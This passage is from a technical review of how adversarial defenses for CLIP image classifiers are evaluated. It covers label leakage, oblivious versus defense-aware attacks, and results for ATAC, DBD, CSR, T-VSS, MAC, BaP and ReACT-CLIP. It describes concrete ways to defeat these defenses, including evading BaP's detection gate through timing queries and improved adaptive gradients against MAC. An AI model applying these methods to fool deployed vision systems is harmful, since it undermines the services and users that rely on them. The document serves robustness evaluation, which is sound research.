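Stopping an attack early keeps the shift in the embedding small. The label-free attack moves the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, without using the correct class. The targeted attack moves it towards a chosen wrong class, so reversing the shift mainly shows which class is wrong. The label-free attack is the weakest of the five against undefended CLIP but the second strongest against ATAC, so an attack's success on undefended CLIP is a poor guide to its success on a defended version.

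All three controls bring the average below clean accuracy. Su and Balogh conclude that the anomaly disappears completely, but on DTD, a dataset of textures, ATAC still scored 49.7% under the early-stopped attack, compared with 38.5% on clean images. One possible reason is that CLIP misclassifies most DTD images before any attack, and if the attack takes a step before checking for an error, even that step carries information about the label.

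They included the largest budget to increase label information, and they took the rise to 88.7% as support for their hypothesis. It does support the hypothesis, but it also shows that the attack is a poor measure of robustness. A budget of 127.5/255 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, as in the earlier test of web-page purifiers. PGD failed to find these perturbations, though anyone could write them down by hand. ATAC would give all the grey images the same label, so if the classes were equally common, its average accuracy on the six datasets would be about 4%.

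The paper does not give the step size for this experiment. If the experiment used the default of ten steps of 1/255, PGD could move each pixel value at most 10/255 from its random starting point and would have left most of the budget unsearched.

Su and Balogh also argue that ATAC remains better than most competing defenses when the attack reveals less, but they compare ATAC's results on the controls with the other defenses' results under ordinary PGD. On the same six datasets, the prompt-tuning defense R-TPT averaged 32.6% under ordinary PGD, so ATAC's lead over it falls from 49 points to 3 when ATAC faces the targeted attack. R-TPT did not face that attack, so it is uncertain which defense would do better against it.

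A different control in the DBD paper gave PGD the label that CLIP predicted for the clean image instead of the correct one. DBD's average accuracy on six datasets fell from about 92% to 66.8%, just below undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. The attack still leaks a label, CLIP's own prediction, and DBD recovers it for almost every image. DBD's accuracy therefore stays close to CLIP's clean accuracy, which doesn't show that DBD is almost perfectly robust. A targeted attack would be a better control.

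### Results for CSR by attack objective

CSR, the defense by Nie and colleagues, also reverses the attack's shift. It blurs a suspicious image, then adjusts the original so that its embedding moves away from its starting point and towards the blurred copy's. Its results show both signs of label leakage. For photographs of aircraft, accuracy was 22.7% on clean images and 31.2% on images attacked with PGD at 1/255. When Nie and colleagues raised the budget to 4/255 and the number of steps from 10 to 50, average accuracy rose in three of their four groups of datasets, including from 69.8% to 78.0% for general objects.

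Nie and colleagues also compared three attack objectives at 4/255, with 50 steps each. The cross-modal attack lowers the similarity between the image and the description of its correct class. The targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, and the label-free attack moves the embedding away from that of the clean image. "AutoAttack" in this table means only its APGD component. The clean accuracies match the paper's ImageNet results.

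| Attack | CSR | TTC | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| Cross-modal, PGD | 60.3% | 2.7% | 46.2% |
| Cross-modal, AutoAttack | 60.1% | 0.3% | 45.9% |
| Targeted, PGD | 46.9% | 25.4% | 46.7% |
| Targeted, DLR loss | 46.4% | 6.8% | 46.3% |
| Targeted, AutoAttack | 45.0% | 6.2% | 46.3% |
| Label-free, PGD | 49.7% | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| Label-free, AutoAttack | 47.6% | 1.6% | 46.0% |

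CSR does best against the attack that reveals the most about the label. It loses 10 to 15 points when the attack's objective changes, and its lead of about 14 points over FARE, an adversarially trained CLIP, disappears under the targeted attacks. TTC does better against the targeted attacks than against the cross-modal ones, so the targeted attacks are not stronger against every defense.

Nie and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that CSR works whatever the attacker's objective. They attribute CSR's higher accuracy under attack to information about the decision boundary that adversarial examples contain. The table suggests that the size of this effect depends on the attacker's objective. Even the 45.0% is only a loose upper bound, because the paper reports no attack on CLIP with CSR running.

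### When AutoAttack hides the anomaly

AutoAttack can make a label leak harder to notice because it leaves the defense little chance of scoring above CLIP's clean accuracy. It returns an image unchanged if the model under attack already misclassifies it (see the section on transfer attacks). When that model is undefended CLIP, the attack reveals labels only for images that CLIP classifies correctly.

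ATAC was about as accurate under attack as undefended CLIP was on clean images. It averaged 60.2% on six datasets under an extended version of AutoAttack at 4/255, while on clean images CLIP averaged 60.8% and ATAC 59.1%. Considered alongside the PGD results, the 60.2% probably means that ATAC reversed nearly every successful attack. On a different set of six datasets, DBD scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, higher than CLIP's 67.5% on clean images.

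If the attack changes only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, the score can look plausible even when the defense is getting the label from the perturbation. An evaluator can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.

### Masked gradients and oblivious attacks

A high score can mean that the attack targeted the defended model but had useless gradients, or that the attack was oblivious, meaning it left out the defense and computed gradients for a different model. Researchers often call both problems gradient masking, but they need different fixes. Masked gradients call for a better approximation or a gradient-free search. An oblivious attack can be fixed by including the defense, and even a crude version of the defense may be enough.

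The quickest way to distinguish a transfer failure from masked gradients is to test the perturbed images on the model that the attack used. In the ATAC and DBD experiments, PGD reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero, so its gradients worked. The same images failed to fool the defended model, which is the transfer failure that Pintor and colleagues' indicators are designed to detect. If an attack computed on the defended model fails on that same model, masked gradients are a plausible explanation.

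The standard diagnostics can flag either problem, but their meaning depends on where the attacker computed the attack.

| Sign | Attack computed on the defended model | Attack computed on undefended CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | Masked gradients or a poor step size | The longer attack transfers less well or reveals more about the label |
| Black-box beats white-box | Masked gradients | The black-box perturbations transfer better |
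| Accuracy rises with the budget | The search is failing, often because of masked gradients | The defense finds the larger shift easier to reverse |
| More steps keep helping | The search has not converged | The attack on CLIP has not converged, or its images are becoming more transferable |

On six datasets, DBD kept about 92% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 75.2% under the one-step FGSM attack, even with its correction at double strength for FGSM. Undefended CLIP shows the usual order, keeping more than 10% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD. PGD never used DBD's gradients, so masked gradients in DBD can't explain the reversal, although DBD's scores alone might suggest them.

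Comparing an adaptive attack with an oblivious one helps detect problems in the adaptive attack. ATAC passes this test because its accuracy was about 8% under the adaptive Lure attack and about 80% under oblivious PGD. This confirms that the high score came mainly from using an attack that did not account for the defense. However, the adaptive attack was itself weak, as the previous section explained. Checking it for masked gradients requires testing the defended model with more attack steps, larger budgets and black-box searches.

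An oblivious attack can also inflate a figure without producing any of these signs. Jang and colleagues report two average robust accuracies for the same TeCoA encoder at 4/255 on the same eight datasets. One is 32.2%, just below the encoder's clean accuracy of 33.4%, and comes from a comparison in which the attacks target the original CLIP. The other is 12.3% and comes from a test in which the attacks target TeCoA itself. TeCoA is a static model with ordinary gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference.

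Nie and colleagues probably also transferred their attacks from the original CLIP to the adversarially trained models. In their tests, TeCoA scored 5.2% on clean aircraft images and 7.9% on attacked ones, which would be very odd if they had attacked TeCoA directly. So their robust accuracies for FARE are probably too high as well, including those in the earlier comparison with R-TPT on a smaller model.

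## What CLIP defenses retain when attacked directly

CLIP defenses lose most of their reported robust accuracy when the attack includes the defense. Jang and colleagues attacked three recent defenses this way. On a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, accuracy was at most 7.2% with each defense, compared with 33% to 51% under the usual attack. Two other papers from 2026 attacked their own defenses with cruder methods and also found large losses.

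### The dispute over the threat model

The usual test runs PGD on undefended CLIP and then gives the finished images to the defended model. Jang and colleagues used it for their main results, with the defense "hidden from the attacker". *ReACT-CLIP* follows the same protocol and cites TTC and four other recent defenses as precedents. It justifies this protocol as reflecting "practical deployment scenarios", in which attackers have the public model but don't know what the user has added to it.

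Anyone can download CLIP's weights, while a company's inference code usually stays on its own servers. Someone who posts an altered image online may not know which systems will process it, so plain CLIP is a sensible target. Attacks on large vision-language models already work this way. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on images that an existing attack had optimised against a set of other models. Its captioning accuracy was 18.0% without a defense and 57.0% with CSR. *Backdoor as Probe* reports a much smaller gain for its defense, BaP, in a similar test on the vision-language model LLaVA, where the captioning score rose from 21.1 to 24.6.

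The weakness of the protocol is that it relies on the defense staying secret. These defenses come from published papers, most of them with public code, and their settings are often fixed. BaP uses the same detection threshold on every dataset, and ReACT-CLIP keeps one calibration for all datasets and attack budgets. Anyone who guesses which defense a service runs can therefore guess its settings too. An attacker with several candidates $F_1,\dots,F_J$ in mind can also attack all of them at once:

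$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb E_\xi\,L\big(F_j(x+\delta;\xi),y\big).$$

An attacker can also detect a defense by querying the service. If it correctly classifies many images that fool public CLIP, it is probably running one. BaP takes 3.75 milliseconds on a clean image and 57.37 on an attacked one, because it corrects only images that trigger its gate. An attacker who can time the replies can therefore learn whether an image triggered the gate and search for perturbations that avoid it, without gradients. Network delays would add noise, but the attacker could average much of it out by repeating each query.

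Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows the whole system except for a short key, which the user can replace if it leaks. A test-time defense's random draws are the closest thing it has to a key, and adaptive attacks already treat them as secret. An oblivious test can support the narrower claim that a defense helps against images made for plain CLIP, but that protection may last only until attackers target the defended model.

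### How R-TPT, TTP and T-VSS work

In Jang and colleagues' tests, all three defenses used the submitted image and 63 randomly altered copies. T-VSS and R-TPT make the copies by cropping, flipping and applying mild changes such as rotation. For each copy, CLIP gives every class $c$ a probability $p_c$. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c ,$$

is low when the prediction is confident.

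R-TPT selects the copies with the lowest entropy and adjusts the text prompt to lower their entropy further. When it combines the predictions, it gives more weight to copies whose embeddings agree with others. TTP adds padding around the image and optimises the padding by backpropagating through the image encoder.

T-VSS leaves both the prompt and the pixels alone and corrects the embeddings. Let $f_0$ be the embedding of the submitted image and $f_i$ the embedding of copy $i$. T-VSS collects the differences $f_i-f_0$ and uses a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions in which they are largest. It keeps the smallest number of directions, $m$, that accounts for 90% of the total squared length. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $V_m$, it applies the same correction to every embedding:

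$$\tilde f_i=\frac{f_i+V_m\alpha}{\|f_i+V_m\alpha\|}.$$

T-VSS chooses the coefficients $\alpha$ in a single optimisation step to lower the weighted average entropy of the predictions. On attacked images with ViT-B/16, $m$ averaged 1.8, so T-VSS typically adjusts about two coefficients. Its robust accuracy under oblivious attack was 45.8% with its own directions and 38.2% with the same number of random ones.

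Lowering the entropy makes a prediction more confident whether or not it is correct. This helps if the perturbation has lost much of its effect on the cropped and flipped copies and most of them favour the correct class. But an adaptive attacker can optimise the perturbation to remain effective after cropping and flipping. If most copies then favour a wrong class, the defense is likely to reinforce the error.

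### Results of the defense-aware attack

Jang and colleagues attacked each defense with PGD and EOT, differentiating through both the random copies and the test-time optimisation. The table compares the results with PGD on undefended CLIP. Flower102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and DTD has 47 classes. The budgets are the same as in the main experiments.

| Encoder and defense | Flower102, oblivious | Flower102, defense-aware | DTD, oblivious | DTD, defense-aware |
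|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 at 4/255, R-TPT | 44.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16 at 4/255, TTP | 47.2% | 0.9% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 at 4/255, T-VSS | 50.6% | 4.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50 at 1/255, R-TPT | 51.9% | 25.8% | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50 at 1/255, TTP | 35.2% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 at 1/255, T-VSS | 54.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% | 26.7% |

On ViT-B/16, the attack removed at least four fifths of each defense's apparent robustness. R-TPT and TTP did no better than random guessing. T-VSS did best in every comparison, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks through the copies and the adaptation remain a serious problem for all three.

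Even when the attacks didn't account for the defense, TTP's score on Flower102 with ViT-B/16 fell from 47.2% under PGD to 26.7% under AutoAttack, while R-TPT and T-VSS each lost only about five points.

On ResNet-50, T-VSS kept about three quarters of its oblivious accuracy on both datasets. This could be because the encoder is easier to defend, but the budget was also four times smaller and the attack may have been much shorter. In the main experiments, PGD took 7 steps on ResNet-50 and 100 on ViT-B/16. Jang and colleagues don't say how many steps the defense-aware attack took. If it also took seven, with the same step size of $\epsilon/4$, a pixel could move at most $1.75\epsilon$.

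### Would the surviving accuracy hold up?

The defense-aware attack estimated each gradient from one run of the defense. Each run covers 64 versions of the image, so this gradient is less noisy than one from a single random crop. Gao and colleagues also found that one sample per step can be enough, but only when the attack takes many small steps, so that the errors can cancel. The errors would have little chance to cancel over seven steps.

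More attack steps and samples would make little difference to R-TPT and TTP on ViT-B/16, where their accuracy is already close to zero. They could reduce T-VSS's accuracy there from a few percent to zero. The ResNet-50 results for R-TPT and T-VSS are the least certain, because accuracy is still high enough that a stronger attack could lower it substantially.

T-VSS also has a feature that could mislead a gradient attack. It chooses $\alpha$ with one step of AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size. On the first step, the recent size is just the component's own absolute value. With $\alpha$ starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the result is approximately

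$$\alpha_j\approx-0.1\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal H}{\partial\alpha_j}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the weighted average entropy. As with the signed steps of earlier purifiers, backpropagating through this step gives the attacker almost no information about how to reverse the correction. The attacker still gets useful gradients through the encoder and the final average. T-VSS's lead could come partly from this obstacle, although R-TPT may share it if it uses a similar step.

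Transfer attacks would help settle the question. The perturbations that reduced R-TPT to 0.0% on Flower102 still work after random crops and flips, so they are good candidates for fooling T-VSS on the same encoder. An evaluator could also remove T-VSS's correction, attack the weighted ensemble that remains, and test the resulting images on the full defense.

A longer direct attack is also feasible on a small set of images. T-VSS takes 0.383 seconds per image on ResNet-50. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an attack with 100 steps and ten samples per step would take about 19 minutes per image, or 32 hours for 100 images on one GPU.

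### MAC

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* introduces MAC, a version of TTC that uses two views of the image. One is the submitted image and the other is an altered copy, rotated by up to 5 degrees, shifted by up to 4% and rescaled by up to 8%. The copy may also get some blur, noise or changes of colour. MAC runs a four-step counterattack on each view, with a budget of 8/255. It then multiplies the counterattack by a weight,

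$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-0.7)/0.01}},$$

where $d_i$ measures how far the view's embedding moves under another random alteration. Finally, it averages the class scores of the two views.

MAC's average accuracy on ten datasets was 45.2% against 100-step PGD computed on undefended CLIP at 4/255, but fell to 17.5% when the attack included MAC. The adaptive attack ran the full defense with new random draws on the forward pass, but *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* describes a backward pass that treats the whole defense as the identity.

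The identity is a plausible surrogate for the counterattack, which leaves every pixel in place. It is a poor surrogate for rotations and shifts, as it is for SmoothShift, because it misplaces the gradient. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 4% shift puts the altered view's gradient off by about nine pixels.

MAC depends most on these same geometric changes. Removing them lowered its accuracy under ordinary PGD from 45.2% to 6.0%, while removing any other type of alteration lowered it by at most 2.9 points. The adaptive attack's approximation was therefore least accurate for the part of the defense that matters most.

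The identity gradient also hides the weight $w_i$ from the attacker. This weight is almost a hard gate, rising from 12% to 88% as $d_i$ goes from 0.68 to 0.72. Keeping $d_i$ below 0.68 would switch off most of the counterattack, but the identity gradient doesn't show the attacker how to do that. A better attack would use exact gradients for the geometric changes, hold the finished counterattack fixed, penalise large values of $d_i$ and average several draws. MAC would probably retain much less than its 17.5% under such an attack.

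In the same experiment, R-TPT scores 36.2% and TTC scores 2.4% under the "MAC-adaptive" attack. That attack targets MAC, so these figures don't show how the three defenses would rank if each faced an attack designed for it.

### Backdoor as Probe

BaP adapts the idea of backdoor attacks, in which an attacker modifies a model to respond to a hidden trigger. The defender edits one layer of CLIP's image encoder so that the typical change in activations under PGD produces a strong response $p(x)$ in a chosen direction. If $p(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau=1.93$, BaP corrects the image with three small optimisation steps. The first two move its embedding away from the starting point, and the third moves its activations towards those of clean images.

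The adaptive attack in *Backdoor as Probe* maximises

$$L\big(f'(x+\delta),y\big)-\beta\max\big(p(x+\delta)-\tau,\,0\big),$$

where $f'$ is the edited model without the correction. This is an Avoid attack, with a penalty that stops once the image is below the threshold. The results are for ImageNet with ViT-B/16, using ten steps at 1/255.

| Weight $\beta$ | Undefended CLIP | BaP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
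| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

At $\beta=0.1$, undefended CLIP misclassifies 99.7% of the attacked images. If the edited model behaves similarly, nearly all the images that BaP classifies correctly must have triggered its gate and benefited from the correction. The attack was not designed to defeat that correction, so a Lure attack is the obvious next test.

The avoidance attack could be stronger. Accuracy rises again at $\beta=1$, which suggests that the penalty at that weight interferes with causing misclassification. Choosing the most damaging $\beta$ for each image could only lower the 27.2% accuracy, and alternating between the two goals would remove the need for a fixed weight.

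The perturbation budget was also small. In a separate test at 4/255, replacing PGD with targeted APGD lowered BaP's accuracy from 57.2% to 35.3% on general-object datasets and from 43.1% to 17.4% on fine-grained ones.

### CSR and ReACT-CLIP

Nie and colleagues give a reason to expect that attacks will struggle to avoid triggering CSR, though they did not attack it directly. CSR blurs the image to remove fine detail and intervenes if the cosine similarity between the original and blurred embeddings is below 0.85. Ordinary adversarial perturbations depend on fine detail, so blurring an attacked image changes its embedding a lot. When Nie and colleagues restricted an attack to coarse patterns, it needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that fine patterns did at 2/255.

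They also derive a conflict between fooling CLIP and avoiding the gate. Let $G$ be the blur, $P=I-G$ the operation that keeps only the fine detail, and $J$ the encoder's Jacobian at the blurred image. Let $g$ be the direction that brings the original and blurred embeddings closer together. Their approximation gives

$$g\cdot\delta\approx-\|JP\delta\|^2 ,$$

so moving along $g$ works against the perturbation $\delta$. However, the derivation assumes that $\delta$ consists almost entirely of fine detail, as in an ordinary attack. The right-hand side is zero for a perturbation that the blur leaves unchanged, and it can be small for a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. The attacker also needs a similarity of only 0.85, so some fine detail is allowed. The result identifies a conflict that the attack must manage, but it doesn't rule out perturbations that achieve both goals.

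In Nie and colleagues' tests outside the usual perturbation budget, CSR's accuracy varied widely with the type of perturbation. On ImageNet, CSR kept 57.3% accuracy under an attack confined to a 32-by-32-pixel patch. Under an attack that adjusted the colours of the whole image, it kept 3.7%, barely above the 2.2% of undefended CLIP, because blurring does not remove a colour change. These results do not bound CSR's accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but a defense-aware attacker would look for perturbations that blurring does not remove.

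ReACT-CLIP corrects the embedding instead of the image. It adds weak and strong noise to the image, compares how far each moves the embedding, and uses the ratio to choose a noise level for ten further copies. If $f$ is the original embedding and $\bar f$ the average embedding of those copies, the corrected embedding is

$$f+2(\bar f-f)=2\bar f-f .$$

Like DBD, this correction overshoots, so pushing $f$ away from the correct class by itself raises the defended model's score for that class. PGD on undefended CLIP pushes $f$ in this direction. An adaptive attacker would focus on the noisy copies and could even benefit from keeping $f$ close to the correct class.

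This probably helps explain why *ReACT-CLIP* reports almost the same robust accuracy at very different budgets. Averaged over 12 datasets, robust accuracy under PGD was 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. The main results all come from attacks on undefended CLIP. A direct attack would need only about 14 encoder passes per run of the defense, and the defense's main operations are differentiable except for the gate's hard threshold.

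### Comparison with fine-tuned encoders

The adversarially fine-tuned encoders TeCoA and FARE are static models, so ordinary PGD on them is already a direct attack. TeCoA uses class descriptions during training, while FARE needs no labels.

Comparisons with test-time defenses often mix the two threat models. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports average robust accuracy across five datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255, with 13.0% for TeCoA, 6.5% for FARE and 36.8% for MAC. TeCoA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.2% to 11.7%, which suggests that the attack targeted the fine-tuned encoder. MAC was tested on adversarial images generated against undefended CLIP, so its lead comes at least partly from an easier test.

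Jang and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison because they include direct attacks on both TeCoA and the test-time defenses. TeCoA uses the ViT-B/32 encoder here, and the test-time defenses use ViT-B/16. The results under attack are for a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Model | Flower102, clean | Flower102, direct attack | DTD, clean | DTD, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 30.8% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
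| R-TPT | 68.7% | 0.0% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| TTP | 67.3% | 0.9% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| T-VSS | 65.9% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 7.2% |

TeCoA is the most robust of the four on both datasets, but its clean accuracy is about half that of the others. The comparison probably overstates the test-time defenses' robustness, because a static model is much easier to attack well than a randomised one that adapts to each image.

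MAC kept 17.5% accuracy under adaptive attack on ten datasets, while TeCoA kept 12.3% on eight of them with the same type of encoder and the same budget. This five-point lead is not convincing because MAC's attacker used such a poor gradient. MAC's clean accuracy was much higher, at 58.7% compared with 33.4%.

Fine-tuned encoders are not very robust at 4/255 either. In *ReACT-CLIP*'s 12-dataset comparison, TeCoA fell from 26.4% at 1/255 to 4.7% at 4/255, and FARE fell from 22.8% to 0.9%.

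A user could also add a test-time defense to a fine-tuned encoder. Jang and colleagues tried several on TeCoA, using an attack that targeted the encoder but ignored the added defense. The table gives averages over eight datasets at 4/255.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 33.4% | 12.3% |
| With a plain ensemble | 28.9% | 19.5% |
| With R-TPT | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| With T-VSS | 30.9% | 22.0% |

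T-VSS appears to add 9.7 points, but the plain ensemble alone adds 7.2, and averaging is easy to attack directly. Several defenses in the 2022 study showed similar gains on adversarially trained classifiers until Croce and colleagues included the defense in the attack. The combination of TeCoA and T-VSS needs the same test, and it is worth using only if it stays clearly above TeCoA's own 12.3% under that attack.
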